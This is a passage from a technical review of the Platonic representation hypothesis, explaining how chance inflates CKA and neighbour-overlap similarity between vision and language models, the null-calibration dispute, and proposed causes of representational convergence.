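CKA behaves differently. Suppose that two layers have $d$ neurons each, and that every activation is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the layers have nothing in common. For $n$ inputs, the numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squared inner products of all pairs of neurons, one from each layer. The inner product of two unrelated neurons is a sum of $n$ random terms that largely cancel, and its average is 0. But its square averages $n$, and squares cannot cancel each other. There are $d^2$ pairs of neurons, so the numerator is about $nd^2$.

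The denominator compares each layer with itself. The $d(d-1)$ pairs of different neurons again contribute about $n$ each. A neuron paired with itself has an inner product of about $n$, and the square of that averages $n^2 + 2n$. The total is

$$d(n^2+2n) + d(d-1)n = nd(n+d+1),$$

which gives

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d+1)} = \frac{d}{n+d+1}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers of 768 neurons would score about 0.43, and two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons would score about 0.80. Lowering the second score to 0.05 would require roughly 78,000 inputs. These figures ignore the step of subtracting each neuron's average, which would change them very little.

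Neuroscientists had already faced this problem, because brain recordings often have many measurements and few stimuli. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that ordinary CKA can reach its maximum even on independent random data.

Gröger and colleagues also prove that width inflates CKA when the layers share a signal. In their example, half of the variance in each layer comes from a common signal, and the true CKA is 0.25. As the layers get wider with the number of inputs fixed, the measured CKA tends to 1. Not all global measures have this problem. In their simulations, representational similarity analysis stayed near zero for unrelated data, because it correlates two lists of distances, and that correlation averages to zero when the data are unrelated.

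Real activations are less extreme than the Gaussian example. A layer of 4,096 neurons usually has most of its variance in far fewer directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all possible mismatched pairings of the inputs:

$$\text{chance CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{P_A P_B}}{n-1}, \qquad P = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

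where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along a layer's principal components. $P$ is the layer's effective dimension. It is 10 if ten directions carry equal variance and the others carry none, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates.

In the Pythia family of language models, width grows from 512 to 4,096 neurons between the smallest and largest models that Shi and colleagues tested, but the highest effective dimension of any layer grows only from 92 to 167. In the three other families they tested, the highest chance level of any layer was roughly 0.13 to 0.22. That is far below 0.80 but still a large part of a typical score, since the best raw CKA between BLOOMZ models and vision models averaged only 0.34 to 0.38.

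### The best of several hundred layer pairs

Keeping the highest score over all layers adds a second source of inflation. A model with 24 layers and a model with 32 form 768 pairs of layers. Even if every one of the 768 scores is pure chance, the highest will be above average. Gröger and colleagues show that for $M$ pairs the expected maximum is at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ describes how much the chance scores vary, and $C$ is a constant. This grows slowly. Doubling the depth of both models gives 3,072 pairs, and the square root increases by about 10 per cent. In a simulation with layers made of random numbers, the highest CKA nevertheless rose steadily as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

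Larger models tend to be wider and deeper. Greater width and greater depth could each make them look more alike, which is the trend the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

### Shuffling the pairs

The correction that Gröger and colleagues propose is null calibration. It needs no formula for the chance level, and it works in the same way for any measure:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired inputs.
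2. Shuffle the inputs of the second model, so that each picture is now paired with the caption of some other picture, and compute the score again. Every model keeps its own representations, and only the link between them is gone.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times.
4. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold $\tau$.
5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

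$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

Suppose that a small language model has a raw CKA of 0.40 with some vision model and a threshold of 0.14, while a larger language model has a raw score of 0.44 and a threshold of 0.20. Both calibrated scores are 0.30, so the larger model's higher raw score doesn't indicate better alignment. The threshold for mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is so low that calibration changes the score very little. For example, a raw score of 0.16 becomes about 0.15.

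If the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffled score must be one too. In each round, researchers apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this procedure for its own measures. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, because the maximum still favors pairs that scored high by chance.

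The shuffled pairings simulate two models with no relationship at all, so a score above the threshold shows only that the models share something, which could be as simple as telling pictures of people from pictures of buildings. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the test set contained several photographs of each event, researchers would have to shuffle in a way that keeps those groups together.

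### The trend on 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the picture-and-caption experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. They used the same 1,024 Wikipedia items and again took the maximum over layers. For each measure, they computed the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models, before and after calibration:

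| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity (DINOv2 only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKA among shared neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The correlations in the table measure whether better language models have higher similarity scores, not how high those scores are. All 204 pairs were more similar than chance on both the global and local measures. After the correction for chance, the tendency of better language models to have higher global scores mostly disappeared. A correlation of 0.45 still suggests some trend, but with only 12 language models from three families, none of these correlations is very precise.

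The first row also has an odd relationship to the 2024 paper. Huh and colleagues had found only a weak trend with CKA, so the main evidence for their hypothesis never depended on it. Their evidence was the nearest-neighbour overlap, and calibration left that alone. (The two reports on CKA may be compatible, since a small but steady rise can still produce a high correlation.)

Gröger and colleagues found the same split when they compared language models with video models. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with capability. Nearest-neighbour overlap rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two larger video models. The smaller video models seem to have limited the overlap.

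These results led them to propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships. They chose the name because Aristotle was Plato's student and wrote about relations between things. The hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one because two models with the same overall geometry must also agree on neighbours, but models can agree on neighbours while arranging everything else differently. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, Gröger says that models may still differ significantly in how they represent the world globally.

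This substantially weakens the evidence for interpretability's assumptions. Agreement on which inputs are close together is one of the weaker similarities two models could have, and it does not guarantee that a rotation or any other simple map would carry labelled directions from one model to the other.

### Whether the correction removes a real trend

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that global convergence is still an open question, because calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove or reverse a trend. They argue from the formula for chance CKA, which gives layers with a high effective dimension a high chance level. Shuffling the inputs and taking the maximum mostly gives the score of the layer pair with the highest chance level. The threshold therefore depends on that pair, even if the models' best real match is in a different pair. If the highest chance level rises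 with model size faster than the best real score does, the calibrated score falls.

They tested this on four families of language models, with the same 17 vision models and 1,024 Wikipedia items. For each vision model, they computed the rank correlation between a language model's size and its linear CKA score, then averaged the correlations across the vision models. An average of 1 means the score rose with every step in size for every vision model.

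| Family | Best layer pair, raw | Best layer pair, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ (5 sizes) | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 (3 sizes) | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA (3 sizes) | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia (7 sizes) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

In LLaMA-1, the first generation of Meta's language models, calibration reversed the upward trend in similarity with model size. But when Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance and calibrated those scores, similarity trended upward with size at both the middle and last layers in all four families.

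BLOOMZ shows the mechanism most clearly. Between its smallest and largest models, the best raw score rose from 0.336 to 0.384, and the threshold rose by about the same amount, from 0.135 to 0.184. For most sizes, however, the highest chance level was in the first two layers of the language model, while the best real matches were usually near the end. The thresholds for the layer pairs with the best real matches stayed between 0.107 and 0.121. When Shi and colleagues subtracted those thresholds instead, the trend was 0.76. For this family, the calibration does seem to have subtracted the wrong threshold.

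LLaMA-1 is harder to explain this way, because its best matches and its highest chance levels are in the same late layers. Subtracting the threshold of the best-matching pair still gave a trend of −0.91. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that calibrating each layer pair *before* taking the maximum would preserve the rise, but the trend was −0.88.

They also measured unbiased CKA, which leaves out each input's similarity to itself. Its average over shuffled pairings is exactly zero, so it has no chance level that could grow with model size. For LLaMA-1, the trend in unbiased CKA was −0.38 at the best layer pair, with or without calibration, and 1.00 at both of the fixed depths. This suggests that the raw rise at LLaMA-1's best layer pair was mostly chance similarity, as Gröger and colleagues would say. The conflict then comes from the choice of layers. The best match anywhere in the model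 and the match at a given depth are different quantities, and here they moved in opposite directions.

The LLaMA-1 figures are weak evidence either way, because three sizes have only six possible orderings and a perfect rise would occur by chance one time in six. For Pythia, which has seven sizes, Shi and colleagues recorded a prediction beforehand that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10, but it fell by about 0.03. This result still fits the general argument, since Pythia's raw scores grew almost four times as fast as its thresholds, but they could not have predicted that growth from the argument alone.

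Shi and colleagues also disagree with Gröger and colleagues about why the maximum is inflated. On the models Shi and colleagues tested, searching over many layer pairs added almost nothing. The average shuffled maximum was 0.00006 above the average for the single pair with the highest chance level. Searching more layers does inflate the maximum in simulations with independent layers, but the effect seems to be tiny in these networks. Width matters only through effective dimension. When they reduced every BLOOMZ and vision model to 128 principal components, the trends at fixed layers barely changed.

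More worryingly, they could not reproduce the size of the original drop. Across their 136 pairs of models, the correlation between linear CKA and capability fell from 0.49 to 0.43 after calibration, whereas in the earlier study it fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they added more models, CKA's correlation fell by 0.10 more than that of nearest-neighbour overlap, but the interval for this difference included zero. Their set did not include the largest LLaMA-1 model, which may explain some of the discrepancy with the earlier study.

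With 1,024 inputs, unbiased CKA scores should vary by only about 0.001 under shuffling, so calibration should make little difference. Shi and colleagues found that it lowered the score from 0.37 to 0.36, but Gröger and colleagues had reported a drop from 0.65 to −0.01, and nobody has explained the discrepancy.

Some evidence for the local hypothesis does not involve a maximum. Using only the last layers and subtracting the average shuffled score, Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour overlap rose with the size of the *vision* models (0.71) and linear CKA did not (−0.04). They suspect that growing chance levels could explain this too, but have not tested it.

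Nearest-neighbour overlap barely changed under any of these calibrations, so chance similarity does not explain the rise that Huh and colleagues reported. However, their clipping of large activations also affected the results. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in overlap was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it, and the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00. Shuffling can't detect this effect, because the shuffled scores are calculated with the same clipping as the real ones.

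## What exactly agrees: neighbours, distances and fine detail

Correcting for chance left neighbour overlap almost unchanged, and Gröger and colleagues concluded that models share local neighbourhoods. How local these neighbourhoods are depends on the size of the test set. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1 per cent, and in such a small collection even the nearest picture may not be very similar. A photograph of a red hatchback could have a lorry and a petrol station among its ten nearest neighbours if the collection contains few other cars.

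### Ten neighbours among 15 million

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when better neighbours are available. The team included Alexei Efros, who had objected to the Wikipedia pictures. They kept the 1,024 pictures from the 2024 experiment as queries but searched for neighbours in larger pools, first a million captioned Wikipedia pictures and then 15 million captioned pictures from the wider web. They removed as many duplicates as they could before searching.

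Between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B, overlap among the 10 nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) fell from 0.135 in the smallest pool to 0.008 in the largest, and overlap of the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The neighbours also got closer. With a million candidates instead of 1,024, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and for captions it rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

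Koepke and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a car. In a small pool, both models may pick the same other car because there is no better candidate. In a large pool, they pick different cars that are both good matches. The nearest picture shows a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption describes a car of the same make, photographed from any angle.

Models can keep much of their overlap in a larger pool. As the pool grew to a million, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes agreed on the nearest neighbour for 59 to 62 per cent of captions, and two DINOv2 models did so for 35 to 45 per cent of pictures. DINOv2 and CLIP, which do not share a training recipe, overlapped less, but their overlap was also fairly stable. No pair within one modality lost more than about half its overlap, while the image-text pair lost about 98 per cent.

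The drop also persisted when Koepke and colleagues reselected the best layers at each pool size, tried larger models and models from other families, or had Google's Gemini rewrite the million captions as descriptions of about 500 words. The longer captions did raise the scores. Most of the matches that remained in the largest pools were near-duplicates that the filter had missed.

An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would give in a pool of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that this is irrelevant, because identical representations would agree on neighbours at every level of detail, and an overlap of about 1 per cent is far from that.

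When *k* grew with the pool so that it always covered the nearest 1 per cent (10,000 neighbours per picture in a pool of a million), the overlap hardly changed. The trend for better language models to overlap more with DINOv2 disappeared with ten neighbours in a pool of a million, but remained with 10,000. That trend, which Huh and colleagues found in 2024, therefore seems to be about broad similarity, such as which pictures show vehicles. In pools of 100,000 videos and 100,000 sound recordings, overlap also fell at fixed *k* and stayed stable at 1 per cent.

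Auditors mostly want to transfer labels from one language model to another, so the figures within one modality may matter more to them than the image-text ones. The within-modality figures are encouraging, although the two OpenLLaMA models are an easy case because they belong to the same family.

### Whether newer models continue the trend

If models are converging, overlap should keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this in the original set-up, with 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours. They used 55 language models, 19 from the 2024 paper and 36 others, including Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS 20B. For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line relating the older models' scores to their overlap with DINOv2, then used it to predict the newer models' overlap. The table gives the fit as *R*², averaged over four sizes of DINOv2. A value of 1 is a perfect prediction,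 0 is no better than always guessing the group's average, and a negative value is worse than that.

| Benchmark | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

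On the last four benchmarks, the newer models got better scores without overlapping more with DINOv2. Leaving out models with extra training in following instructions or reasoning did not change this. With CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), the linear trend did not hold on any of the six benchmarks.

I would not read too much into the most negative figures, because the line for school mathematics was a loose fit to begin with.

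The set-up could also produce a plateau even if models were still converging. The vision models stayed the same, and the short Wikipedia captions limit how well any language model can match the vision models. On the same 1,024 pictures, RSA between image and language models was lowest with the original captions, higher with one-sentence Gemini captions (0.48) and highest with long ones (0.64).

### Several captions for one picture

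The 2024 experiment paired each picture with exactly one caption, but many captions can fit one picture and many pictures can fit one caption. Koepke and colleagues tested how this affects overlap, using a dataset with 12 generated pictures for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real picture. Overlap with *k* = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added pictures per prompt, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions per picture.

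This fall comes from a flaw in the measure. Once the pool holds 12 pictures of the same prompt, each picture's nearest neighbours are mostly other pictures of that prompt. The prompt itself appears only once, so its nearest neighbours are other prompts, and the two lists no longer match. CKA and RSA barely changed on the same activations (CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as pictures were added), so the models' overall arrangement of the inputs stayed much the same. Koepke and colleagues accept this reading and treat the result as a limit of neighbour overlap, not as evidence of misalignment.

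### Coarse categories and fine order

Koepke and colleagues studied what image and language models share using ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They had Gemini caption each picture at several lengths, then compared DINOv2 with 12 language models, using null calibration to correct for chance. They judged the resulting scores against the vision ceiling, the score that good vision models reach when compared with each other.

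| What the score compares | Image-text score as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA, all pictures | 83–92% |
| RSA, all pictures | 51–58% |
| RSA, only pictures within the same class | 77–85% |
| RSA, averages of whole classes | about 84% (0.79 against 0.94) |

CKA and RSA differ so much because CKA mostly reflects the directions with the most variance, while RSA gives every distance the same weight. Koepke and colleagues showed this by rebuilding the activations of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA 3B from their largest principal components. With three components, RSA between the two models was 0.75. Adding the rest lowered RSA to 0.55 but lowered CKA by only 0.01.

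The smaller components contain more than noise. Noise would also have lowered the agreement between two vision models, but including these components reduced their RSA by only 0.02, and by 0.003 for two language models. So the fine order is consistent within each modality but differs between them. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. They borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, for the world as one kind of animal perceives it.

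The within-class figure fits this conclusion less well. The order of pictures within a single class is about the finest detail this test measures, yet the image and language models come closer to their ceiling there than over all pictures. With 1,000 classes, almost all pairs of pictures come from different classes, so much of the missing agreement must concern comparisons across classes, such as whether a particular dog photograph is closer to a certain fox or a certain cat.

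The ceiling also favours models of the same modality, because two vision models receive the same pixels, whereas a caption is only someone's description of the image. Koepke and colleagues respond that longer captions stopped helping after 100 to 250 words, so missing information can't be the main problem. That argument is reasonable, but the later words of a long caption may not contain the details that a vision model uses.

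### Shorter distances in a larger pool

Shi and colleagues accept that overlap falls in larger pools but dispute what the fall means. Suppose two maps of a country disagree about the position of everything by up to 5 kilometres. If the maps show only 1,000 towns, about 30 kilometres apart, they will mostly agree on each town's ten nearest towns. If they show every house, the ten nearest houses may all be within 100 metres, and the two lists will have almost nothing in common. The maps are just as accurate in the second case, but the test is stricter because ten neighbours cover a much shorter distance.

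Their "crossing law" makes this precise. A boundary around an input encloses its *k* nearest neighbours in the first model. In the second model, some of those neighbours fall outside the corresponding boundary and some other inputs fall inside. The number of neighbours that change always lies between these two counts. If the second model's distances vary independently, the two counts have the same expected value at some boundary, and the expected number of changed neighbours is close to that value. Overlap therefore depends on how the models disagree about inputs near the boundary, which moves inwards as the pool grows if *k* is fixed.

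Shi and colleagues measured the effect on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, using sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures and *k* = 10. The median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Other kinds of pairs lost much less:

| Pair of models | Slope on a log-log plot | Change in overlap when the set doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, different seeds | −0.01 | −1% |
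| Two different vision models | −0.21 | −14% |
| A vision and a language model | −0.57 | −33% |
| Unrelated models (chance) | −1.00 | −50% |

Scores stayed nearly constant when *k* was a fixed share of the set. At the same share, median scores for *k* = 100 were within 4 per cent of those for *k* = 10, although *k* = 1 fitted this pattern less well.

Scores at a fixed *k* from sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and the change of scale explains at least part of the fall. But it can't explain why scores fall for some pairs of models and not others. Distances shrink in the same way for two Pythia models trained from different seeds, yet their score barely falls, so they must agree in fine detail where vision and language models do not. The reply supports Koepke and colleagues on this point. It also shows that differently trained vision models disagree with each other in fine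 detail, so the problem also occurs within a single modality.

The crossing law has not yet been properly tested on real models. Shi and colleagues planned a test, but every method they tried for estimating the necessary quantities failed a preliminary check. In an informal comparison, the law predicted a slope of −0.24 for vision-language pairs, much shallower than the −0.57 they observed.

### Which inputs are linked, and how far apart they are

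*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* raises a different objection to the local reading. CKA is global rather than local and, unlike neighbour overlap, depends on the size of distances. If only one measure's trend survives calibration, either difference could be the cause. To separate these explanations, the paper compares which inputs are linked and how long the links are, each at a local and a global scale.

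The local links are the usual nearest neighbours. The global ones come from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build it, list all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and go down the list, linking each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects it. Suppose that the distances are 1 for cat and dog, 1.5 for dog and wolf, 2 for cat and wolf, and 3 for cat and jellyfish, with the other two pairs farther apart. The tree links cat to dog and dog to wolf, skips cat and wolf because they are already connected through dog, and then links cat to jellyfish. For *n* inputs there are always *n* − 1 links, and spanning-tree overlap is the share of them that two models have in common:

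$$\text{tree overlap} = \frac{|T_X \cap T_Y|}{n-1}.$$

If a second model linked jellyfish to wolf instead of cat and kept the other two links, the overlap would be 2/3.

The tree is global in the sense that it has to connect all the inputs. If the inputs form two distant clusters, each input's nearest neighbours may all lie in its own cluster, but the tree must contain a link between the clusters. Most of the links can still be short.

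To bring in distances, the paper gives each shared link a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d^X_{ij} - \log d^Y_{ij}|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d^X_{ij}$ and $d^Y_{ij}$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after dividing each model's distances by their 90th percentile. The tolerance $\tau$ sets how much a mismatch costs. If a link is 10 per cent longer in one model, its weight is 0.91 with $\tau$ = 1, 0.39 with $\tau$ = 0.1 and almost 0 with $\tau$ = 0.01.

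Tree overlap was above chance for every one of the 204 pairs of vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues used, with the same calibration. It rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across pairs. Adding the distance weights lowered both scores by similar proportions. Neighbour overlap kept 86 per cent of its value with a tolerance of $\tau$ = 1, 39 per cent with $\tau$ = 0.1 and 6 per cent with $\tau$ = 0.01, while tree overlap kept 83, 35 and 5 per cent. If every shared link had the same mismatch, the results for the two larger tolerances would correspond to lengths that differ by roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

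The scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, so how the trend with model size changes is more informative. The next table gives the average rank correlation between model size and similarity within model families.

| Size of | Links | No weights | $\tau$ = 1 | $\tau$ = 0.1 | $\tau$ = 0.01 | $\tau$ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Neighbours | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
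| Language model | Tree | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision model | Neighbours | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision model | Tree | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

Larger models agree more on which inputs belong together, but this trend weakens when the distances must match too. The paper concludes that relations converge at both scales, while distances converge much less. The trend weakens much more slowly for vision models and is still clear at a tolerance of 0.1. Experiments with 143 pairs of video and language models showed a similar overall pattern.

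### How global the spanning tree is

Shi and colleagues point out that the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. This is the input's shortest link, so the building procedure reaches it before anything else has been connected to that input. One link can join at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours, so nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of any tree. In the trees Shi and colleagues built from 2,047 Wikipedia items, the share was 84 to 85 per cent.

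Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, about 88 per cent of the links shared by the two models' trees were nearest-neighbour links. Tree overlap is therefore mostly another measurement of nearest-neighbour overlap, which makes the correlation of 0.968 much less surprising.

The evidence that models agree globally, and not only on nearest neighbours, comes from the remaining links, which Shi and colleagues call bridges. At the middle layers, 93 per cent of model pairs shared more bridges than expected by chance, and at the last layers all pairs did. Bridges make up about 15 per cent of each tree but 12 per cent of the shared links, so a bridge was roughly three-quarters as likely to be shared as a nearest-neighbour link. It is unclear whether agreement on bridges grows with model size, because the only trend that Shi and colleagues report, for the BLOOMZ family at the last layer,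 was positive but not statistically significant.

### Ordering the criteria by strength

Shi and colleagues suggest that much of the dispute comes from researchers testing claims of different strength. They arrange the possible criteria in an order, from the strictest to the loosest:

1. All distances are equal in the two models.
2. All distances are equal after rescaling one of the models. Linear CKA is then 1.
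3. All distances have the same order, from the closest pair of inputs to the farthest. RSA with rank correlation is then 1.
4. Each input ranks the other inputs in the same order.
5. Each input has the same *k* nearest neighbours.

Two models that match exactly on one criterion also match on all the later ones, but not the other way round. The spanning tree is on a separate branch. Models that order all distances the same way have the same tree, but models can have the same neighbours and different trees, or the same tree and different neighbours. This is because building a tree involves comparing pairs that have no input in common, such as cat–dog and wolf–jellyfish, whereas a neighbour list compares only distances from one input. This branching structure is a lattice in the mathematical sense, and Shi and colleagues call their proposal the lattice representation hypothesis. Its first part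 is that the criteria a pair of models meets describe what the two models share, which is more a way of organising results than a prediction.

Two models that match exactly on a strict criterion also match on the looser ones, but real models never match exactly. When the match is partial, a high score on a strict criterion does not guarantee a high score on a looser one, as the high CKA of wide, unrelated layers shows.

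With that caution, most of the findings turn out to be compatible:

| Work | Agreement it supports | Agreement it questions |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs | None, and the hypothesis claims agreement on all distances |
| Gröger and colleagues | Neighbours, increasing with capability | An increase in CKA with capability |
| Koepke and colleagues | The nearest 1 per cent, and broad categories | Close neighbours in large pools, and the full order of distances |
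| *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* | Neighbours and spanning trees, increasing with size | An equally strong increase once distances must match |

Models could still agree on the order of all distances and differ only in how they stretch them, for example by exaggerating large distances. That would lower CKA but leave every neighbour list intact. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting curves that convert one model's squared distances into the other's. In the median pair, using any steadily rising curve explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch than using a straight line. Vision and language models therefore also differ in the order of the distances, which fits the RSA of 0.55 that Koepke and colleagues found on ImageNet.

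The ordering is not enough to tell whether agreement on distances grows with model size, because the CKA result also depended on the choice of layers and on clipping.

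## What makes representations alike: data, objective, architecture or the world

Something must cause the agreement that remains after the correction for chance. There are four obvious candidates, and they predict different things:

| Possible cause | What to expect if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Training data | Agreement falls when training sets overlap less, and on inputs unlike anything in them |
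| Objective | Agreement falls when models train on the same inputs for different tasks |
| Architecture | Agreement falls between different designs, even with the same data and task |
| The world | Agreement survives all these changes, as long as each model gets enough information about the same things |

The causes are hard to separate in commercial models. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that versions of GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Most large language models also share the Transformer architecture and the objective of predicting the next token. A model can only learn about the world through data, so the useful test is whether two models would still form similar representations if they learned about the same things from different data.

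### Three pressures towards one solution

Huh and colleagues explain convergence by three pressures. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to separate dogs from cats could rely on ear shape, but one that also has to name breeds and judge distances could not. Every additional training example constrains the representation in the same way. The second is that a larger model is more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one, whatever its architecture. The third is a bias towards simple solutions, which should keep a large network from fitting the data in some needlessly complicated way of its own. Deep networks tend to find simple fits even when the objective doesn't reward simplicity, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias grows with size.

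These pressures would explain why large, general models agree more than small, narrow ones, but not whether the models converge on features of the world or of the dataset. If most horse photographs on the web carried the same photographer's watermark, detecting it would be a simple and effective way to recognise horses, so the same pressures would lead many models to represent the watermark.

Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that models may be alike partly because their makers have similar aims and equipment. Researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware.

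### Inner products and co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues worked out what the shared representation would be for one idealised kind of model. Their world is a sequence of discrete events, each with exactly one picture and one caption. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell positive pairs, which come from events close together in time, from negative pairs, which come from events drawn independently. It can use only the inner product of the vectors that represent the two observations.

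The best possible guess depends on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

The pair *a*, *b* turns up among the positive pairs with probability $P(a,b)$ and among the negative pairs with probability $P(a)P(b)$. The log odds that such a pair is positive are therefore its PMI plus a constant, which depends on the overall numbers of positive and negative pairs. If the learner uses the inner product as its estimate of the log odds, the best solution is

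$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \text{PMI}(a,b) + c.$$

As a made-up example, suppose that a camera moves between a park and a harbour and records one thing at a time. These are the counts for 80 pairs of things recorded close together:

| | Dog | Lead | Boat | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Lead | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Boat | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Anchor | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

Each thing accounts for a quarter of the recordings, so by chance the pair "dog, lead" would come up 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 of the time. It actually comes up 8/80 = 0.1 of the time, so its PMI is log(0.1/0.0625) = 0.47. For "dog, boat" the PMI is log(0.025/0.0625) = −0.92. A single neuron can reproduce this table. If its value is 0.83 for dog and lead and −0.83 for boat and anchor, the inner products are 0.69 within each group and −0.69 between groups, which is the PMI plus about 0.22.

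Because each event has one caption, a second model trained on captions would have the same counts and so the same inner products. But its neuron could just as well be negative for dogs and positive for boats, since rotations and reflections don't change inner products. The derivation therefore gives no reason to expect the two models to have the same individual features.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted how often colours occur near each other in photographs and built a representation from the counts. Its layout roughly matched the layouts they got from language models, and both resembled how people perceive differences between colours.

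Bangachev and colleagues doubt that PMI explains convergence in general, for several reasons:

- PMI depends on the dataset, and may differ between training sets and between pictures and text. Photographs of dogs often include a lead, for example, but people who write about dogs may rarely mention one.
- Representations have at most a few thousand dimensions, while a full PMI table would cover billions of items. The inner products can match the table only if it has low rank, which means that a few thousand dimensions are enough to reproduce it. Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence for this.
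- Some PMI tables do not fit any set of vectors. If salt and pepper each occurred near the other more often than near more of themselves, the squared distance between their vectors could come out negative, which is impossible.
- Models such as CLIP multiply the inner products by a factor called the inverse temperature, which they adjust during training. This changes the best solution, and the inner products no longer equal PMI plus a constant.
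- The derivation covers contrastive learners. It is less clear what it implies for language models and other image models.

The dependence on the dataset matters most for interpretability. Two models could match perfectly by this mechanism just because photographers like the same subjects.

### A theorem about training pairs

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) also starts from pairs, but its models are closer to those researchers actually train. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give the two members of a training pair similar vectors. The easiest way to do this would be to give every input the same vector, so the objective includes a second term that keeps the vectors spread out.

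The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states. Each modality turns a state into an observation, such as a photograph or a caption, and different states always give different observations. There are two further conditions. The training pairs in every modality must link the same states equally often, and the objective must have only one best solution, apart from rotations of it. JEPAs trained separately on each modality then learn the same representation up to a rotation. The proof is short:

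1. Each observation belongs to exactly one state, so we can rewrite any function of the photographs as a function of the states, and do the same for the captions.
2. The objective depends only on which states form pairs and which vectors they get. Written in terms of states, it is therefore the same for both modalities.
3. Both models solve the same problem, and its best solutions differ only by a rotation.

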